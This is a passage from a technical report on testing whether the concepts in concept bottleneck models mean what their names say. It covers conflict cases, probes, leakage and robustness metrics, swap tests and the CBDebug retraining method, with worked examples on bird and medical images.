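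Two real datasets gave similar results. On images of skin lesions with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, correcting every concept raised a CBM's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free CBM started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image and ended at 68.8%. On photographs of 25 bird species with image-level labels, the CBM with human-labelled concepts improved from 39.6% to 70.6%, while the label-free one fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. Without interventions, the label-free model is still the better choice on these birds. The bird result comes from a single training run.

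Skirzyński and colleagues also let a language model make the corrections, and compared it with a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept. The language model was about as accurate overall. But the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections across the oracle and discovered concepts, while the language model's achieved only 11%. With the oracle concepts alone, the language model's corrections lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. The language model was no better than chance at recognising knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Swapping only the two correctors' answers about knees almost exactly reversed their results with the oracle concepts. Accuracy averaged over concepts can therefore be as misleading about the corrector as it is about the model.

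### Concepts fitted to a finished network

A developer can also leave an existing network unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the network's internal values. If $h$ is the vector of internal values for an image, a linear probe calculates $w \cdot h + b$ and predicts "present" if the result is positive. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of internal values. To remove the concept, the developer subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along this direction:

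$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

This removes whatever the probe has learned to use, which may not be the concept. Suppose a network's first internal value is 1 for a red wing and −1 otherwise, and its second is 3 for a forest and −3 otherwise. If all red-winged birds in the training data are in forests and all other birds are elsewhere, standard training from zero weights gives a probe with weights proportional to (1, 3). The probe uses both values but relies more on the forest value because it is larger in magnitude.

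| | Internal values | Probe's score | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing, forest | (1, 3) | 10 | (0, 0) |
| No red wing, no forest | (−1, −3) | −10 | (0, 0) |
| Red wing, no forest | (1, −3) | −8 | (1.8, −0.6) |
| No red wing, forest | (−1, 3) | 8 | (−1.8, 0.6) |

The probe is 100% accurate on held-out images like the training images but always wrong on the conflict cases in the last two rows. The removal eliminates 90% of the background signal's variance but only 10% of the wing signal's, and in the conflict cases the first value still reveals the wing's colour. However, a second probe trained on images like those in the first two rows can only guess, so a developer may wrongly conclude that the network no longer represents red wings.

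The example is extreme because the two features always agree and each has its own internal value. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues observed the same tendency in classifiers trained on CLIP's vectors in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*. They started each class's weights at the vector for its name, such as "fire truck", and trained them on labelled images. The weights moved towards the vectors of things that accompany the class, such as firemen for fire trucks.

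The researchers then used an image generator to test whether this mattered. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in all 1,000 images generated from the prompt "a photo of a peafowl". For the prompt "firemen and a peafowl", it predicted "peafowl" for only 5.3% of the images and "fire truck" for 93.4%. The difficulty of labelling an image with two subjects doesn't by itself explain why the model chose a fire truck. These classifiers predicted object classes, but a concept probe trained in the same way is no better protected against correlated features. If every fireman in the validation set stands near a fire truck, validation accuracy can't reveal the error.

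A probe can also fail on new inputs when the information it needs is still there. Skirzyński and colleagues trained probes on the concept vectors of CEMs to distinguish pointy feet from flat ones. Probes trained and tested on robots with foot shapes that the CEM had never encountered were at least 99% accurate, so the vectors still contained the information. Probes trained on familiar foot shapes were between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones across four CEMs. The CEMs' label predictors also made less use of the information for unfamiliar feet, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the network's answer depends on what the probe found.

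### Editing the wrong concepts on purpose

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* also fits concepts to a finished network. It keeps CLIP's image and text networks fixed and trains new layers that convert their vectors into concept values.

As described earlier, raising the values of the concepts that an image's labels marked as present made this model more accurate on birds, while the same edit with shuffled labels made it much less accurate. Shuffling did not change how often each label occurred. Across five random shuffles, the difference in accuracy between the two edits was 29.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28.5 to 30.8). Raising a similar number of concept values at random would therefore not have helped as much.

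The control is weaker evidence that the values represent what is visible. The detector searched each training image only for concepts listed for its true class. If the test labels were made the same way, each edit also gave the model information about the correct class, and shuffling removed that information as well as the match between names and values. A separate experiment on ImageNet suggests that such information has a large effect. Deleting every concept not listed for an image's class raised accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%, almost as large a gain as the 5.3 points from the edits. The deletions required no information about what was visible in the image.

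The result also depends on the size of the edit. On birds, an edit four times as large as the one that worked best lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 71.7%. Replacing all the concept values with the yes-or-no labels, which is closer to what a user does in an ordinary CBM, lowered it to 58.6%. The benefit from small edits therefore doesn't carry over to full replacement. The low accuracy doesn't prove that the values are meaningless, because, as the researchers point out, the labels miss some visible concepts and replacement gives the model inputs unlike those it received in training.

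In another check, the researchers gave GPT-4o the names of 60 bird concepts and asked it to tell the images with the highest predicted values for each concept from randomly chosen ones. It succeeded for 76.7% of the concepts, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that many predicted values are related to the concepts they are named after, but images with high values for "curved beak" would also contain many curved beaks if the concept model were responding to the bird's species rather than its beak.

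## Which tests can validate a concept before people intervene on it?

A detector of curved beaks and a detector of species with curved beaks give almost the same values on ordinary photographs. To tell them apart, a developer needs photographs of birds whose beaks don't match their species, or photographs edited to change only the beak. Other tests check whether the concept values, or the network that produces them, contain information beyond what the concept's name describes.

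### How many conflict cases are enough?

Accuracy is a much better test when the developer calculates it separately for each combination of concept and proxy. The background detector from the forest example gets every conflict case wrong, so even a few such cases would expose it. Detecting weaker reliance on a proxy takes more images.

Suppose a developer wants to accept a detector that is right on 90% of the images in one cell and reject one that is right on only 80%. The developer tolerates a 5% chance of accepting the worse detector and wants an 80% chance of accepting the better one. By the normal approximation, the number of images needed is

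$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8\times0.2} + 0.842\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}}{0.9-0.8}\right)^2 \approx 83,$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard normal curve with 5% and 20% of the area beyond them. The detector passes if it gets at least 73 of the 83 images right. Telling 90% from 85% would take about 283 images.

Each conflict cell in the forest example held 2.5% of the photographs, so a developer who collected photographs at random would need about 3,300 to get 83 in each. One who collected only conflict cases would need 166. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, and ten photographs of the same bird on the same branch contain little more information than one.

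Testing many concepts requires even more images. With 112 concepts and one suspected proxy for each, there are 224 conflict cells. If every detector were only 80% accurate in its conflict cells, about 11 of the 224 tests would still pass by luck. Keeping the chance of even one lucky pass below 5% takes about 275 images per cell, though the same image can be used to test several concepts.

What-if questions need stricter evidence because they rely on the argument that a detector with almost no errors in any cell must be following the concept. To be 95% confident that a detector's error rate in a cell is below 1%, the developer has to test it on 299 images from that cell and find no errors.

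People have to label these images individually, because class-level labels leave the cells for unusual birds empty. Generated images, such as the birds with unusual attributes in *SUB*, can fill the cells, but a detector may fail on them just because they look artificial. Generated birds with the usual attributes for their species provide a control. If accuracy is low on these too, the artificial look may be the cause.

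A test set of this kind covers only the proxies that somebody thought of.

### Changing one thing in the image

A more direct test is to edit the wing and the background separately and measure how much the value for "red wing" changes each time. Both measurements are needed because a value that never changes would pass the background test.

Edits need controls because the concept value may respond to traces of the editing. If the developer recolours a wing, recolouring the tail with the same software shows how much of the response comes from the software. Occlusion needs at least two control masks of the same size, one over an unrelated part and one over a random area. In bird images, covering an unrelated part often changed concept values at least as much as covering the relevant part.

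*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* reports that masking the background of bird photographs lowered a standard CBM's concept accuracy from 90.8% to 85.3% and its task accuracy from 65.3% to 36.0%. The large drop in task accuracy suggests that the background matters, but part of the drop may occur because a bird on a blank background is an unusual image. The experiment compared models with one another and did not include a different kind of mask as a control.

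Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, turned such comparisons into an interventional robustness score. It tests the condition called D1, that a concept value ignores everything except its own concept. The score starts from the post-interventional disagreement,

$$d\Big(\mathbb E\big[M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)\big],\; \mathbb E\big[M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i,\, G_{-i}\leftarrow g_{-i})\big]\Big),$$

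which is the distance between the average concept value when only the concept's own factor $G_i$ is fixed and the average when the other factors are fixed as well. As Marconato and colleagues describe the next step, the developer takes the largest disagreement over all settings of the other factors and averages it over the settings of $G_i$.

If the wing is fixed as red and half of the birds are in a forest, the background detector's average value is 0.5. Setting every bird's background to forest raises the average to 1, so the disagreement is 0.5. The disagreement is 0 for a detector that depends only on the wing, and about 0.34 for the predictor that combined wing and background as well as the data allowed.

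Computing the score does not require edited images. Suter and colleagues show that labelled observational data can be enough, because the developer can compare images within each combination of the other factors and then weight the combinations by how common they are:

$$p\big(x \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)\big) = \sum_{g_{-i}} p\big(x \mid g_i, g_{-i}\big)\, p\big(g_{-i}\big).$$

This works only if no factor causes another, someone has labelled all the factors, and every combination of factor values has images. The researchers mention a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in some colours. No data can supply the terms in the sum for the missing combinations of shape and colour. The score therefore misses the same problems as accuracy when conflict cells are empty, and it also misses any factor that nobody labelled. In its original form, it compares only averages, so it would not detect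 a background that turned a steady 0.5 into a random mix of 0s and 1s.

### Two metrics for alignment

Linear DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) tests whether each concept value corresponds linearly to one factor. The developer rescales the concept values and factors to between 0 and 1, then fits a linear regression that predicts the factors from the concept values, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary coefficients to zero. The score is highest when the predictions are accurate and each concept value has a large coefficient for only one factor.

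According to Marconato and colleagues, such a linear map implies both D1 and D2, the condition that the average concept value always rises or always falls with its factor. A high score is therefore good evidence of alignment on the data used. A low score is harder to interpret, because a concept value that rises steadily with its factor along a curve satisfies D2 but not the linear test.

Correlated data cause a more serious problem. Suppose a representation of the forest photographs has only one value, "red wing". If the value comes from a perfect wing detector, its coefficient is 1.0 for predicting the wing and about 0.9 for predicting the forest. If it comes from the background detector, its coefficient is about 0.9 for the wing and 1.0 for the forest. The coefficients are spread equally in both cases, so only their order distinguishes the detectors, and with a correlation of 1 that difference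 disappears too. On a balanced set, each detector has a coefficient of 1 for what it actually detects and 0 for the other factor.

Marconato and colleagues prefer to test the two conditions separately, using the interventional robustness score or a similar measure for D1 and a rank correlation for D2. For the rank correlation, the developer changes one factor while keeping the others fixed. For each pair of settings, the developer records the squared distance between the settings and the squared distance between the average concept values. Spearman's correlation then measures whether larger changes in the factor go with larger changes in the average concept value.

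The test detects the wrong order in the model that represents small, medium and large birds as 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Small and large birds differ most in size, but their values are closer together than those for medium and large birds, so the rank correlation between differences in size and differences in value is −0.5. The values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give a correlation of 1. The values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 are also in the right order but give only 0.87, so a correlation somewhat below 1 doesn't prove that the order is wrong. For a yes-or-no concept, only one change is possible and the correlation is undefined, so the developer just checks that the average value differs between "present" and "absent".

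None of these metrics suits concepts that affect each other in the world, such as the temperature and colour of metal. Marconato and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Looking for leaked information

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a learned concept value reveals than the true concept does. Their concept-task leakage score for concept $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

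where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label. In the example with cats and dogs, the predicted value for fur reveals the species and the true value doesn't, so the score is 1, its maximum.

The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i;\hat c_j)}{\sqrt{H(\hat c_i)H(\hat c_j)}} - \frac{I(c_i;c_j)}{\sqrt{H(c_i)H(c_j)}}\right).$$

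In a cancer model, for instance, the value for a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) might also encode its stage (how far it has spread). Grade and stage are correlated in patients, so the second term subtracts the information they already share.

To test the scores, the researchers picked pairs of models with nearly the same concept and task accuracy but different responses to corrections. They used an artificial tabular dataset, TabularToy, and two sets of simple images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The last column of the table shows how far the models' task accuracy after all corrections fell below the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts.

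| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Shortfall after all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft values | 99.3% | 0.0 points |
| TabularToy | Raw scores | 99.5% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | Raw scores, more weight on concepts | 99.3% | 0.0 points |
| dSprites | Raw scores, less weight on concepts | 99.2% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | Soft values, more weight on concepts | 100.0% | 0.0 points |
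| 3dshapes | Soft values, less weight on concepts | 100.0% | 67.4 points |

In the last two rows, both models have perfect concept accuracy, yet correcting every concept ruins one model's predictions. The leakage scores identified the worse model in all three pairs. Because the researchers selected these pairs, the results show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

Across a wider range of models on six versions of the datasets, the shortfall had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.84 with concept-task leakage and 0.48 to 0.86 with interconcept leakage. The paper describes the correlation with concept-task leakage as significant on every dataset, but its table gives a p-value of 0.059 for one of them. Concept-task leakage predicted the shortfall better than an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, on all six datasets, while interconcept leakage did so on only three. The scores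 are useful for comparing candidate models, but they don't replace a test with corrections, and all the evidence comes from artificial data.

The leakage scores also measure something different from the conflict cases. With hard values, the background detector follows the background whether the species depends on the background or the wing, but its leakage score changes. If the species depends on the background, the detector's output is more informative about the species than the true wing colour is, and the concept-task leakage is about 0.12. If the species depends on the wing, the output is less informative, and the leakage is 0. The score is positive where correcting the wing colour makes answers worse and zero where correcting it helps, so here it tracks how useful the output is for predicting the species, not whether the output represents wing colour.

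Both scores can miss information spread over several concepts because they are computed from values singly or in pairs. Suppose the values for fur and tail are each 0.97 or 0.94 at random, but are always equal for cats and different for dogs. Neither value alone predicts the species or the other value, so both scores are 0. A label predictor with more than one layer could still predict the species from the two values together.

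CEMs need a separate analysis because estimates of mutual information have different biases for vectors and for single numbers. Parisini and colleagues therefore compared CEMs with each other, without subtracting the information in the true concepts. They found that the vectors contained information about the label at every setting they tried. Giving the concept labels more weight increased the information each vector contained about the other concepts, even on data where the concepts were practically independent.

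### Sorting the filters behind a concept

The concept integrity score from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* measures activity further inside the network, in the filters whose outputs the concept predictor uses. The researchers sort the filters into groups with similar activity and calculate how strongly each filter correlates with each concept. Group coherence (GC) is high if the filters in a group mostly respond to the same concept. Concept coverage (CC) is high if most of the filters relevant to a concept are in one group. The final score is $\sqrt{\text{GC}\times\text{CC}}$, so a low value for either lowers it.

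On the bird photographs, the standard CBM scored 0.50 and the CEM 0.36, although the CEM had slightly higher concept accuracy. The score therefore measures something other than accuracy. A CBM trained with an extra penalty that encourages tidy groups scored 0.62. It gained more from corrections than the CEM, but not quite as much as the standard CBM, which had a lower score. The evidence that the score predicts responses to corrections is therefore weak, and each result comes from one training run. The score also depends on the number of groups. For the CBM with the extra penalty, it fell from 0.69 with 8 groups to 0.38 with 64.

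A group of filters that all respond to forests would look coherent and concentrated if forests appear with red wings in the data. The researchers acknowledge that a high score can reflect such shortcuts.

### Swapping the parts of two models

If "fur" means the same thing in two models, one model's concept predictor should work with the other's label predictor. In the cat-and-dog example, a second model could learn the reverse code, giving tail a higher value than fur on cats. Both models would have perfect concept and task accuracy, but combining the first model's concept predictor with the second's label predictor would misclassify every animal.

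When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez swapped concept predictors and label predictors between five CBMs trained on the bird photographs, task accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy depended on the quality of the concept predictor, and was lower when one weak concept predictor was paired with any label predictor, including its own.

They also gave each label predictor the true concept values but shuffled which value belonged to which concept. Accuracy fell from at least 98% to about 0.5%, the same as random guessing among 200 species, so the label predictors were not merely counting how many concepts were present.

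On artificial images of coloured shapes, swapping the models' parts reduced task accuracy to chance when the concept labels had little weight in training. But these models had a concept accuracy of only 51.6%, so measuring concept accuracy would also have revealed the failure. Models with high concept accuracy that fail only when their parts are swapped would be stronger evidence that the swapping test is useful.

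Disagreement between concept predictors can also show which individual predictions to distrust, and detecting it doesn't require labels. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five models gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 for "grey legs", which is a reason to ask a person to check the legs. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable, because the models may all rely on the same proxy.

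The table compares the tests, including corrections by the people who will use the model.

| Test | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss | Data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on conflict cases | Reliance on a suspected proxy | Proxies nobody suspected, leakage in soft values | Image-level labels for concept and proxy, about 83 images per cell |
| Editing one thing at a time | Response to the wrong change | Changes nobody tried | Edited or rendered images, with control edits |
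| Occlusion | Values that don't depend on the relevant part | Which other evidence the model uses | Part locations and control masks |
| Interventional robustness score | Dependence on any labelled factor | Unlabelled factors, values that never change | Labels for all factors, images in every combination |
| Linear DCI | Concept values that mix factors | Mixing hidden by correlated data | Labelled factors, preferably balanced |
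| Rank correlation | Scrambled order in a graded concept | Dependence on other factors | Several settings of one factor, others fixed |
| Leakage scores | Extra information in one value or a pair | Some proxies, codes spread over several values | Concept and task labels |
| Concept integrity score | Mixed or scattered filters | Tidy filters that respond to a proxy | Filter activity and concept labels |
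| Swapping | Codes private to one model | Proxies that the models share | Several independently trained models |
| Corrections by users | Corrections that make answers worse | Wrong meanings that did no damage in the test | Users' concept values and true task labels |

### A procedure for validation

These tests suggest an order of work. That order, its first and third steps, and the rules for acting on the results are this report's synthesis. The other steps combine tests that the named researchers proposed.

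1. Write down which concepts people will overwrite, on what kinds of input, and whether they will correct mistakes or ask what-if questions.
2. Train label predictors on the true concept values, starting with a linear one, as Parisini and colleagues recommend. If even a flexible one is inaccurate, the concepts don't determine the answer. A CBM built on them will either be inaccurate or tend to leak.
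3. Ask someone who knows the subject what tends to accompany each concept. Collect conflict cases for those proxies, have people label each image separately, and set the pass mark before running the model.
4. Change each concept alone and then each suspected proxy alone, with control edits. For graded concepts, add the rank correlation that Marconato and colleagues suggest.
5. Calculate the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues and swap parts between models, as Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did. Treat a bad result as a reason to investigate, but don't let a good one replace the conflict cases.
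6. Let the intended users correct concepts on inputs where they would normally intervene. Record the loss before and after each correction, and count harm and useful gain separately, as Lai and colleagues did.

Steps 3 to 5 mainly test a concept's meaning, and step 6 tests its usefulness. A concept can pass one part and fail the other. If "red wing" responds to the wing but correcting it makes answers worse, the problem is probably in the label predictor or in other concepts that are still wrong. The developer can display the value but should not let people overwrite it until the cause is clear.

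If corrections help even though the concept's value partly depends on the background, a developer might allow corrections on inputs like those in the test, but not what-if questions. The test in step 6 also has to use the values people enter when they look at the image, not an oracle's class-level labels.

### Can a failed concept be repaired?

Correcting a concept fixes one answer but doesn't change the concept predictor. A lasting fix requires changing the labels, the data or the training.

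The evidence so far that image-level labels help is mixed. When Saralajew and colleagues trained on these labels, their small-patch network responded to the right part of the image more often for bodies and wings but still rarely for tails, and an ordinary CBM identified fewer species. Careful labels from experts might work better than the crowdworkers' noisy ones.

Decorrelated data are the best option when someone can produce them. In Heidemann and colleagues' scenes, training on uncorrelated shapes gave higher accuracy for the icosphere than reweighting the correlated ones. Both experiments compared models trained in different ways, so they suggest what a repair could achieve but don't test one on a model already in use.

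In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) have a person look through a finished model's concepts and remove those that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "beach" in a bird classifier. Removal alone can fail because the remaining concepts still encode the beach, or because the model relied on the beach so heavily that it performs badly without it. An earlier version of the work, *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, also warns that removal is not enough when the concept predictor is incomplete or mixes concepts.

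Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model after the removal. It first records the values of the removed concepts for every training image, which saves someone from labelling the backgrounds by hand. It then makes a copy of these records with the task labels shuffled, so that labels and backgrounds no longer go together, and trains a classifier to tell the shuffled records from the originals. If $\eta$ is the classifier's probability that a record is from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is

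$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Suppose two bird species are equally common, half of the photographs show a beach, and species and background match in 95% of images. Each of the two common combinations makes up 47.5% of the originals but 25% of the shuffled copy, so a perfect classifier gives $\eta = 25/72.5$ and a weight of about 0.53. Each rare combination gets a weight of 10. A developer who had recorded the backgrounds by hand would calculate the same weights.

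These large weights on a few images can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters images in the common combinations. For example, it might add bamboo from a land background to a photograph of a waterbird on water, but leave a waterbird on land unchanged. It then retrains both parts of the model on the altered and weighted images.

Enouen and Galhotra tested the method on PIP-Net, whose concepts are recurring image patches, and on a CBM fitted to CLIP. The largest improvement in worst-group accuracy over the original model was 26%. Because this figure measures only the final answers, it doesn't show that the remaining concepts match their names or that people can correct them successfully.

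CBDebug removes unwanted concepts, but "red wing" in the forest example is a wanted concept that the model predicts from the wrong evidence. Deleting it would remove the concept the user wants to correct. A developer could adapt the weighting by shuffling the "red wing" labels instead of the species labels, which would break the link between wing colour and forest. This would still require some conflict cases to weight and a reliable value for "forest".

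Changes to training can reduce leakage, though they don't necessarily correct a concept's meaning. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one concept predictor with five label predictors, each given a random selection of the concepts. With a weight of $\lambda=0.1$ on the concept labels, this raised accuracy after swapping from 26.1% to 48.6% on the coloured shapes. The ordinary model reached 100% with $\lambda=1$, so more weight on the concept labels worked better in this case. Parisini and colleagues also found that more weight reduced leakage in CBMs, but never to zero, and that too much could make training fail.

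*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* instead penalises the total information that concept values contain about the image. In a jointly trained CBM with soft values, one version of the penalty raised species accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% and concept accuracy from 95.6% to 96.1%. The paper also reports less leakage and better responses to corrections. However, a value that records a forest contains no more information than one that records a red wing, so the penalty does not favour the wing over the forest.

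### Testing the repaired model

A developer who uses a set of conflict cases to find a fault and choose a repair needs different images for the final test. Suppose ten attempted repairs all leave accuracy in a cell at 80%. If each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If one did pass, the developer would keep that model and wrongly believe the repair had worked.

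Setting aside a second group of conflict cases at the start avoids this, but doubles the number of images needed. The first group is still useful for checking that the known fault is gone. The second should come from different birds and places, or from different patients and hospitals, because randomly splitting one collection would leave the same accidental correlations in both groups.

The new test also has to check for new proxies. A model that can no longer use the forest may rely on the perch instead, and the original conflict cases might not separate the perch from the wing. Retraining can also change how much each concept counts towards the answer, so users need to repeat their corrections on the repaired model, even those that worked on the old one.
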